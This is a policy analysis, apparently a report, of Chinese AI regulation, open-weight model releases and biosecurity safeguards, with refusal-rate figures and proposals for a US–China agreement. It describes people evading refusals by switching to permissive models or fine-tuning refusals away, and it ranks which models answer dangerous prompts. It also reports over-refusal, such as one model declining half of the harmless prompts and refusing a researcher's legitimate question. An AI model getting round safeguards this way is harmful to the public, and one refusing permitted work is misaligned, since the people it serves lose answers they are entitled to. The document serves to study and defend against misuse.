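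The standard's general rule on refusals may even discourage caution in biology. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Read literally, this requires it to answer dual-use questions that are phrased in calm scientific language. DeepSeek V4 Pro behaves much like this, reliably refusing only openly harmful requests. Many older American models were just as permissive, so the Chinese standard can't fully explain DeepSeek's behavior.

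In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks, including the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks. The 2025 standard, which developers are now tested against when they file, omits this warning and does not mention biological weapons.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

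The warning reappeared in a document with less force, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released on 15 September 2025. Both bodies answer to the CAC. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework. As quoted in China Daily, it says that models often learn from broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some can also look up outside documents. It warns that without proper governance, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn how to design, make and use such weapons.

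Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework as containing perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge. The 2024 edition had already mentioned access to nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

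One of the framework's remedies is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* with a list of terms and a classifier. Chinese developers already have to use such tools to remove banned content from training data. Extending them to pathogens would require a new word list and examples labelled by experts. This would be a small addition to an existing process, but no rule requires developers to make it.

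The framework is weaker on open models. It warns that defects in a published model can spread to every product built on it, and that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure it proposes is better assessment of how security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. That would not address models that are released without flaws but lose their refusals when someone fine-tunes them.

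The framework is not binding, but it could lead to binding rules, because it grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, and invites regulators in each sector to adapt the scale. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards much faster than the United States does. Standards for labelling AI-generated content, for example, followed the first edition within about a year. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, lists a draft as part of this work whose title refers to grading AI applications, so a developer that only publishes weights might fall outside this standard too.

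Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

### Running a service and publishing weights

Neither the Measures nor the national standard contains a rule on publishing weights. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to offer a service, and uploading weights to Hugging Face does not clearly count as offering a service. The standard covers models that run on a user's device, such as an assistant built into a phone. For these models, the provider must activate the service through official channels, include a module that screens answers and keeps logs, and send out updates. When someone downloads GLM-5.2 to a rented server, there is no provider to do these things.

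Most leading open-weight models also run as public services in China, so their developers should have filed and tested them anyway. Under the 2024 document, anyone who builds a public service on another company's model must choose one that the regulator has on file, which gives model developers another reason to file. But these requirements do not apply to hosts in other countries, and they do not address subjects missing from the test.

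The regulator's powers after launch also depend on the provider running a service. A provider that discovers users breaking the law must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, keep the records and report the matter. The regulator can warn a provider that breaks the Measures, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, order it to suspend the service. Suspending DeepSeek's chatbot would not affect the copies of V4 Pro that people already have.

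### Beijing's debate over open weights

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 8 July 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. They also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. The reported aims were to protect national security and keep control of valuable technology, rather than to stop foreigners from misusing it.

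Other observers expected worries about misuse to produce the same result. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thought that as open-weight models approached the cyber and biosecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, China might find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (quoted in Shen, 2026).

Nine days later, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that many people took as an endorsement of open weights, because he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that they read too much into one line. Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness dates to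 a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

Webster adds that the government could stop companies from publishing weights whenever it chose, by law or by other means, so officials must have judged the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. They could see large benefits, since open models win Chinese technology users around the world, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. It is reasonable to infer that officials accepted the risks, but this doesn't show that they considered biological misuse. Few biology tests have been published, so officials may have had little evidence on the subject unless CAICT's unpublished evaluations covered it.

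Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would trigger a crackdown, because people in China need verified identities to reach large audiences online and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible trigger, although it had not yet been enough to cause one.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). Twenty-three of them involve AI, including large models and agents. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the draft would ban the export of AI techniques for generating malicious code and restrict the export of those for finding software vulnerabilities, because terrorists or other non-state groups could use such tools against critical systems.

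The announcement also lists five biomedical technologies, some related to pathogens, but treats them separately from AI. The spokesperson's examples of dangerous AI all involved cyberattacks.

The draft is lenient toward publishing weights. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as approval more or less on filing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that the proposed controls don't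 cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

This appears to be the first Chinese rule to apply to the publication of weights. Unlike the 2023 Measures, which cover only services, it covers only the transfer of a model. Registration is a commercial formality in which the exporter reports the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. These requirements suit a licence sold to one foreign company better than a file that anyone can download, and they do not include safety results. Officials could later add safety results to the registration requirements.

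For now, a company's own rules can be stricter than the state's. DeepSeek's 3 December policy requires separate approval before the company publishes the weights of a model it already offers online, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

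## Why the least protected model sets the level of protection

DeepSeek's approval rule and Anthropic's classifiers each apply only to one company's models. A person refused by one model can ask another the same question, so the public's protection depends on all the developers together. Economists study such situations in the theory of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them.

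In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a flat, circular island whose residents each own a wedge of land reaching the shore and build a sea wall along their own stretch. A flood comes in over the lowest wall and spreads across the island, so the height of that wall determines how safe everyone is, and building the other walls higher adds no protection. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good.

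Other public goods combine people's efforts differently. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, because avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide helps equally wherever it happens. A new vaccine depends on the best effort, because one successful laboratory can supply the world even if all the others fail. Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* applies these distinctions to international problems and treats smallpox eradication as a weakest-link case. The virus remained a threat to every country until 1977, when Somalia, the last place where it spread naturally, stopped it.

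How much Claude's refusals reduce the danger depends mostly on how hard the person asking is willing to try. If people give up when Claude refuses, the reduction is proportional to the number of people who use Claude. If they turn to a less protected model instead, Claude's refusals achieve little until the least careful developer improves.

Hirshleifer's islanders also have a good reason to build their walls as high as their neighbours', since a low wall would let the sea flood their own land too. An AI developer has less reason to match its competitors' safeguards. A pandemic would reach Beijing as easily as Boston, but a company that publishes a permissive model (one that refuses few requests) gets all the customers it attracts and bears only a small part of the risk.

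### One permissive model answers almost everything

For a given request, let cₘ be the quality of the answer that model m could write, and let aₘ be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it refuses. A determined user who tries every model and can recognise the best reply gets an answer of quality

B = the largest value of aₘ × cₘ among all available models.

The protection people get depends on the most capable model that will answer. Suppose a closed model could write an answer worth 80 points out of 100 but refuses, a newer open-weight model gives an answer worth 60, and an older one gives an answer worth 30. The closed model's refusal lowers B, the score of the best available answer, from 80 to 60. If the newer open-weight model also refused, B would fall to 30, but it can't fall to zero while the older model still answers.

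BioTIER gives real values for the refusal half of this formula. Marshall and colleagues calculated how many of the 398 dangerous prompts a person could get answered by using several models. They counted a model as refusing a prompt if it refused at least seven times out of ten.

| Models the person can use | Dangerous prompts answered |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 379 (95.2%) |
| Two permissive models | 384 (96.5%) |
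| Six models | 388 (97.5%) |
| All 52 models | 388 (97.5%) |
| Four leading closed models | About 60% |

Every model refused the remaining ten prompts, nine of which came from the catastrophic set. If the person keeps asking, this group shrinks to four prompts that every model refused on all ten attempts.

Adding other models to DeepSeek-V3.1 exposes so few new gaps in refusals because the refusals are nested. A strict model tends to refuse nearly everything a more permissive one refuses, and more. Two Grok models were partial exceptions, refusing a somewhat different set of requests from models with similar scores. The nesting means that a person rarely has to combine several models to find a gap, because one very permissive model already has most of them.

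The closed models in the table are the July versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8 answered no prompt that the other three all refused. Adding Grok and Gemini to GPT-5.5 raised the number of answered prompts by only 9.3%, so the least strict model largely determines how many prompts are answered among closed models too.

If every closed model refused all 398 prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 would still answer 379, so a person willing to use all 52 models would lose answers to at most nine. Protection also varies among models from the same company. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28.1%, because Anthropic concentrated its strongest protections on its most capable models. That choice is reasonable if the quality of a model's answers matters as well as whether it answers.

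### The months that safeguards buy

BioTIER counts any substantive answer, regardless of quality, and older models usually give worse answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from August 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored highest on the virology test among the open-weight models that Reflection AI compared, but it refuses a third of the dangerous prompts. A person whom GLM-5.2 refuses can go back to DeepSeek-V3.1, with some loss of quality.

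If every closed model refused all dangerous requests, someone seeking dangerous help could still use the best permissive model. That model trails the best closed models by some months, a gap researchers call the frontier lag. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay access to an ability by about that long. With a four-month lag, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January reaches everyone in May.

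SecureBio uses the shorter estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, four months, and concludes that even the most robust safeguards on closed models give little practical security while capable, permissive models are freely available. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, which compared open-weight and closed models released since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at the level of an American model six months older and estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

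Epoch's scores are consistent with a lag longer than four months. The average gap on its index was 8 points, which Epoch describes as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), which puts it between five and eight months behind. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is wider than 8 points, so the index is too imprecise to give the lag to the nearest month.

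Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In cybersecurity, the estimates from Barry and from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* range from four to seven months. Six months is a fair middle estimate for general ability.

None of these figures measures ability in biology. The lag there is probably shorter, because in CAISI's tests the Chinese models scored much closer to the American ones in science than in programming.

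In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. A week later, Adler (2025) warned in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that a downloadable model of similar ability would follow and that nobody could enforce safeguards on it. Adler had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B Thinking passed Claude Opus 4 on Epoch's index in late July 2025, two months after Opus 4 came out, with 145.8 points against 143.4. The Qwen model refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts on BioTIER. The index scores are close enough that the order could be wrong, and the index is a poor guide to the ability that worried Anthropic, since it ranks OpenAI's o3, released a month before Opus 4, above both models. Still, by the best general measure available, Anthropic's safeguards protected a lead of a few months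 at most.

A delay is valuable only if someone uses it, as defenders did in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. In biology, six months is enough to warn governments and test a model carefully, but rarely enough to develop, approve and distribute a vaccine.

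The delay also protects less as permissive models improve. Once a free model can give novices most of the help they can use, a better model's refusals withhold only the rest. Several Chinese models already score more than twice as high as virologists on text-only troubleshooting questions. That result doesn't prove that they help novices in a laboratory, and nobody has established at what level extra ability stops mattering. If the useful help is mostly with work that text-only tests leave out, safeguards on closed models may protect more than these scores suggest.

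### How one unprotected model affects other developers

Leading American companies' safety rules account for the weakest-link problem. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which determines when its models need extra safeguards, the company may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

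Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. The company reasoned that if another developer had already created a serious danger, its own contribution to the risk would be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

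Such provisions follow from the sea-wall comparison, since a high wall doesn't keep the water out if the wall beside it is low. But if the competitor is as permissive as DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenAI can easily keep its promise to stay more protective. The requirement not to raise the overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

Refusal rates so far have not generally fallen towards those of the most permissive models. When SecureBio retested four closed models in July 2026, some rates had risen and others had fallen. The three companies with written provisions could change a filter for reasons unrelated to Chinese models, and a fall in refusals may be an attempt to reduce false alarms. The provisions are still a reason to watch the refusal rates of American models after each strong open-weight release.

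Existing permissive models also make it easier to justify publishing new ones. When OpenAI tested a deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss in 2025, it compared the result with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not substantially advance it. If every developer reasons this way, the small increases compound. Ten releases that each exceed the best existing model by 5% would together raise the level of capability by 63%.

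Chinese models affected the decision about gpt-oss, which then became part of the baseline for later releases, including Chinese ones. A developer can avoid this effect by comparing its model with a fixed level of ability as well as with competitors, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can transfer capabilities from protected models to unprotected ones. If it helps Chinese developers catch up, it shortens their lag behind American models, so the American models' own answers reduce the delay that their safeguards provide.

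However, safeguards on one model may limit what another can learn by copying it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. It suggests that Anthropic's classifiers, which block advanced requests about cyberattacks, kept answers to those requests out of the copied data. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on a web browser's code, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

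If this explanation is right, a classifier that withholds dangerous answers from users also keeps them out of competitors' training data. But Kimi K3's result also fits the usual lag in cybersecurity. The American models may have had more practice on such tasks.

The second benefit is probably smaller in biology. Kimi K3 scored about as well as the other leading open-weight models on SecureBio's virology and pathogen questions, so it shows no obvious gap in the topics where Claude blocks answers. Models learn most of their biology from textbooks and papers in pretraining, which a competitor's classifier does not affect. Anthropic has also reported that copying can pass on dangerous biological ability even when the copied answers contain little biology.

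### How many people would look for the weakest link?

The formula describes a determined user, whose method Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". They point out that it takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist. Many would-be attackers, however, may be careless, impatient or badly informed. Someone who asks the chatbot already on their phone and gives up after a refusal is affected only by that chatbot's safeguards.

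Let s be the share of people with dangerous requests who keep looking after a refusal and find DeepSeek-V3.1. If the rest only ever use Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers 3.6% of the dangerous prompts, the share of dangerous prompts that get an answer is

s × 95.2% + (1 − s) × 3.6%.

If one person in ten keeps looking after a refusal, about 13% of the prompts get an answer. If half do, the figure is 49%. If everyone instead starts with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and one in ten moves on after a refusal, about 69% get an answer. Raising GLM-5.2's refusal rate to 65%, about what Beam achieves, would cut that to 41%. Improving refusals in the model people already use therefore helps somewhat, even while DeepSeek-V3.1 remains available.

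Nobody knows the true value of s. The public evidence that people switch models comes from working scientists, such as those whose platform moved to more permissive models after Anthropic banned its accounts.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a more ordinary example from September. Its author and a molecular biologist, Joshua Quick, asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 answered, and Quick marked both at 85%, above the 75% he gave Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one marker, but it shows how a safeguard can cost a legitimate researcher an answer and leave the information just as easy to find.

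Scientists with a deadline have a stronger reason to try another model than someone acting on a passing impulse. But biosecurity planners worry most about persistent people. Making a pathogen takes months of work, and a person who can't get past one refusal is unlikely to finish it. Serious attackers probably nearly always try another model after a refusal, so the least protected model sets the level of protection against them. Average refusal rates matter more for the much larger number of curious or reckless people.

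The formula also ignores the record that a refused request leaves with the developer, because it counts only the answer the person finally receives.

B is also an upper limit for unskilled users, because it assumes they can tell which answer is best. A novice with six conflicting answers may follow a wrong one. Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to expect this, since participants often failed at DNA assembly after models gave them wrong sequences. But a user can ask one model to check another's work, so several models together may be more useful than the best one alone. No published trial has tested this.

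### Cost, old releases and other countries

The expense of running a very large model is a weak barrier to misuse because people can pay a host to run it. Few people can buy the hardware for Kimi K3, but the bede.im comparison used OpenRouter and cost $4.59 in total, including 5 cents for DeepSeek's complete answer and 99 cents for Kimi K3's. A person who uses a host leaves payment details and perhaps logs. Someone who wants secrecy has to rent or buy servers, or settle for a smaller model. Cost therefore matters most to people who want to use the best permissive model in secret.

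A resident of Hirshleifer's island can raise a low wall next year, but a developer cannot withdraw copies of a model that other people already hold. DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses somewhat more of the dangerous prompts than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but the older model still answers 379 of them. The set of available models only grows, so B can rise but can't fall. A stricter GLM or Qwen in 2027 would keep new abilities from the public for a while, but people would still have the abilities of the 2026 models.

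Developers outside China also release open-weight models that answer dangerous prompts. Even if every Chinese model had refused all 398 of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral publishes under a permissive licence, would still have answered roughly 360 of them. It is not among the most capable open-weight models, so the quality of the answers would have fallen, but their number would have barely changed.

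Quality might not have fallen everywhere, since Reflection's Beam matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on the virology questions. Beam answered about a third of the dangerous prompts in Reflection's own run, and someone able to fine-tune it could probably remove most of its refusals cheaply, as others have done with Kimi K2.5. Restraint by Chinese developers alone would therefore protect mainly against people who can switch models but can't alter one, a large group that probably includes most novices.

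Marshall and colleagues want the field to adopt a shared minimum definition of dangerous biology, so that a person gains nothing by trying another model. They also warn that identical safeguards could have the same blind spots. BioTIER has already found one, the only topic on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. A shared definition that omitted this topic would leave the same gap in every model's safeguards.

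### The argument against restricting American developers

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in an interview with Hall that tighter American limits on powerful AI would do little to stop capable models from spreading. Once models are freely available, he argues, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a handful of companies.

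According to BioTIER's figures, if closed models refused all 388 answerable prompts, at most nine would become unanswerable. A rule that stopped only American companies from publishing weights would do little more, because the most permissive capable models are Chinese. American researchers would also lose Beam and gpt-oss, which refuse more than the Chinese models do.

The main reply to Stoica's argument is that it is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have than for those that open-weight models already have. If American companies dropped their safeguards because DeepSeek's are weak, the delay of about six months would disappear, and a person with dangerous questions could ask each new leading model on the day of its release.

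Adler draws a different conclusion from the same facts. He argues that the world needs safe enough practices for handling dangerous models, and he calls getting every relevant developer to adopt them "the adoption problem". On this view, DeepSeek's weak safeguards are a reason to get DeepSeek to adopt such practices, and if American developers abandoned their own safeguards, fewer developers would have a working example to copy. Adler concedes that few people want to use biological weapons and that obtaining laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Both factors lower the risk from every permissive model, but neither makes one developer's safeguards a better substitute for another's.

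Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. This weakens Stoica's argument about hosted models, where the host controls that system, but not about self-hosted ones, where the user does.

Stoica's worry about concentrated power is a separate objection to a few companies deciding who may use the strongest models, and it would remain even if their refusals worked perfectly. A company can partly address this objection by refusing only the narrow set of catastrophic requests and answering the rest, including dual-use questions from researchers whose identity it has checked. Stoica's argument is stronger when a model refuses more broadly, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the autumn when it declined about half of BioTIER's harmless prompts.

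## What a US–China agreement on model safeguards could change

Adler wants every relevant developer to adopt safe practices. The American and Chinese governments are best placed to make that happen, because companies in their countries make nearly all of the strongest models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about incidents, but have not announced any safeguards that models must have before release.

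### What the 2026 summits produced

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A Chinese official then said they had also decided to start government-level talks on AI. The White House had not confirmed this, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries news, although Trump told Fox News that he had discussed AI with Xi. Talks did follow, and in July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected them to begin with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

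US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade and finance officials therefore led the talks. They are suited to negotiating over chips and tariffs, but a safeguard against biological misuse would need other agencies to take part.

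By the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the US and China had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, and neither passage mentions biological misuse or open weights. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the Chinese statement as one page and light on details. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but China's State Council continued to call it AI.

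Bessent came closest to discussing model safeguards on 10 November, when he told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say which dangers the tests would cover.

Nine days later the leaders met again in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. But he also opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

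The clearest result from Shenzhen was an agreement, described by Bessent, that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on "minimum guardrails", but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks mentions one, so the report is weak evidence of any new commitment. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

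### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists have gone further than the governments. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, issued a joint statement in Beijing. The signers, who included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. They also asked governments to register the most advanced models and be able to stop dangerous ones from spreading. At a later meeting in Venice, participants called for research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims.

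The Beijing red line is in effect a limit on uplift, and it names biology, which the official statements do not. But its signers did not define "substantially" or choose a test, and they could not commit any company to it. The statement is useful mainly because it shows that senior scientists in China and the West can agree on what they want to prevent.

In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, a policy brief for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, Goldsmith argues that the risks created by open models belong to no single state, which gives Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate even while relations are poor. He recommends that the United States build up its intelligence on biological threats, including by watching online forums for people collaborating on harmful models, and be willing to exchange some of what it learns with China.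 He also recommends that countries agree on standards for screening work on dangerous agents in private laboratories.

Goldsmith's proposals would not test or limit any model. This gives laboratory screening an advantage, because it works the same way whether a person got advice from Claude, a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 or a textbook. Intelligence sharing is harder to imagine, because a report about a suspicious group can reveal how an intelligence agency found the group.

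### A shared biology test before release

An agreement on the models themselves could start by requiring every developer to run a common test before publishing weights and share the results with both governments. SecureBio's virology questions could measure ability, and its BioTIER prompts could measure refusals. Reflection ran both on Beam and published the scores, so an American company like Reflection would have to change little. DeepSeek would have to test much earlier than it did for V4 Pro, whose outside assessment appeared 105 days after the weights.

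Published weights make a false report easy to catch. CAISI could download a Chinese model, repeat the test and compare the scores, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same with Beam. A developer might test one version and publish another, so the two governments could ask for the file's hash in advance. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file does, so anyone who downloads the model can confirm that it is the version the developer tested. A developer might also train a model on the test questions, which testers could detect by keeping some questions secret, as SecureBio does.

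Closed models are much harder to check. Chinese testers can't download Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they would have to send their questions through a service that may block them. The United States could therefore verify most Chinese results, but China would have to take most American ones on trust. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as supervised access to a closed model for a Chinese laboratory.

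Refusal scores and ability scores also differ in how long they remain useful. A refusal score describes only the unaltered model, because users can fine-tune its refusals away. An ability score is a minimum for every copy, because users can add skills to a model. The most informative test therefore measures what a model can do once its refusals are gone, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. For this test, the developer must build a version intended to be good at dangerous biology and keep it from leaking. Both governments may be reluctant to have companies in the other country build such a version.

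A pre-release test can help prevent misuse only if somebody acts on the score.

### A common capability threshold

The two governments could agree that companies will not publish the weights of any model that scores above a certain level. This would burden Chinese companies most, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai win users by publishing their best models, or nearly their best. Alibaba already withholds the weights of its strongest models and would lose less. OpenAI, Reflection and Nvidia would face the same limit on their open-weight models, but American companies earn most of their money from closed ones. To make the burden more equal, the agreement could also require classifiers and identity checks on closed models above that level. Anthropic and OpenAI already have much of this, so American companies would still give up less.

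A capability limit on open-weight releases could not be set at the level of human experts, because several published models already outscore them on virology questions. It would have to be set above the level of the models people can already download, so it would limit only future models. That is a sensible aim, because no rule can recall models that are already out.

Precision would be a problem as well. Suppose the two sides set the line at 70% on the 107 text-only virology questions. If the questions are treated as a random sample of all the virology questions that a tester might ask, a model whose true level is 70% has a standard error of

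√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 107) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

The model's score could easily land anywhere between 61% and 79%. Narrowing that range to three points either way would take about 900 questions, which specialists would have to write and check. A company that had spent heavily on a model would contest a ban based on a difference of two or three points.

Compliance is easy to observe because companies publish the weights openly. If a model above the threshold appeared on Hugging Face, laboratories in both countries could test it within days, and neither side would need to inspect the other's offices. However, they would discover the breach only after the release, when it could not be undone. The threshold must therefore deter companies beforehand, which means that each government must be willing to penalise its own. The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights whenever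 it chose. The Washington Examiner reported in July that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident linked to China. Officials could not cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

An agreement could also require developers to leave certain biology texts out of their training data. Chinese companies would have to extend the filters they already use for banned content, and American ones would have to agree on what to remove. Developers that sell closed models to drug companies would resist a rule covering every model, because their customers pay for knowledge of virology. A rule limited to open-weight models would avoid that objection, and a developer could still offer a version trained on the omitted texts through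 its own service.

The governments could start from public lists. The United States publishes its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins it regulates most strictly, and China publishes a catalogue of microorganisms that cause human disease. But a filter based on organisms would be too crude, since a developer that discarded every document about influenza would also discard a lot of ordinary medical writing. The filter needs to recognise dangerous methods, and the experts who can identify those are reluctant to write them down.

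Filtering across languages remains difficult. Cooperation would help, because Chinese and American specialists could label examples in their own languages and pool them.

Neither government could inspect the training data of the other country's developers, which runs to trillions of words and includes material that companies consider trade secrets, but both could test the finished models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored near chance on biology questions, so the agreement could use that as its pass mark. The test would also catch a developer that filtered its training data and then restored the knowledge by training on answers from a competitor's model.

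Filtering outlasts trained refusals after publication, but someone with the right texts can cheaply undo it, so this term would mainly hold back novices.

### Staged release

Developers could agree to offer a model only through their own services for a fixed period before they publish the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. American companies that publish weights would have to add a similar delay. Either government could check compliance by comparing the date the service opened with the date the weights appeared.

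The delay would have to be long enough for testing. CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it, so Moonshot's 11-day wait would have been too short for that assessment. A month would probably be enough for the virology questions and BioTIER, but not for a trial with people, since the largest one took eight weeks.

Staged release protects only until the weights are published, so in biology the delay helps only if a bad test result can cancel publication. Staged release therefore does little without a threshold for cancelling, but developers need a delay of this kind to test a model against that threshold.

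### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the only one of these terms that the governments have accepted, and they have left most of it undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They also have not said publicly whether a suspicious series of virology questions would count as an incident.

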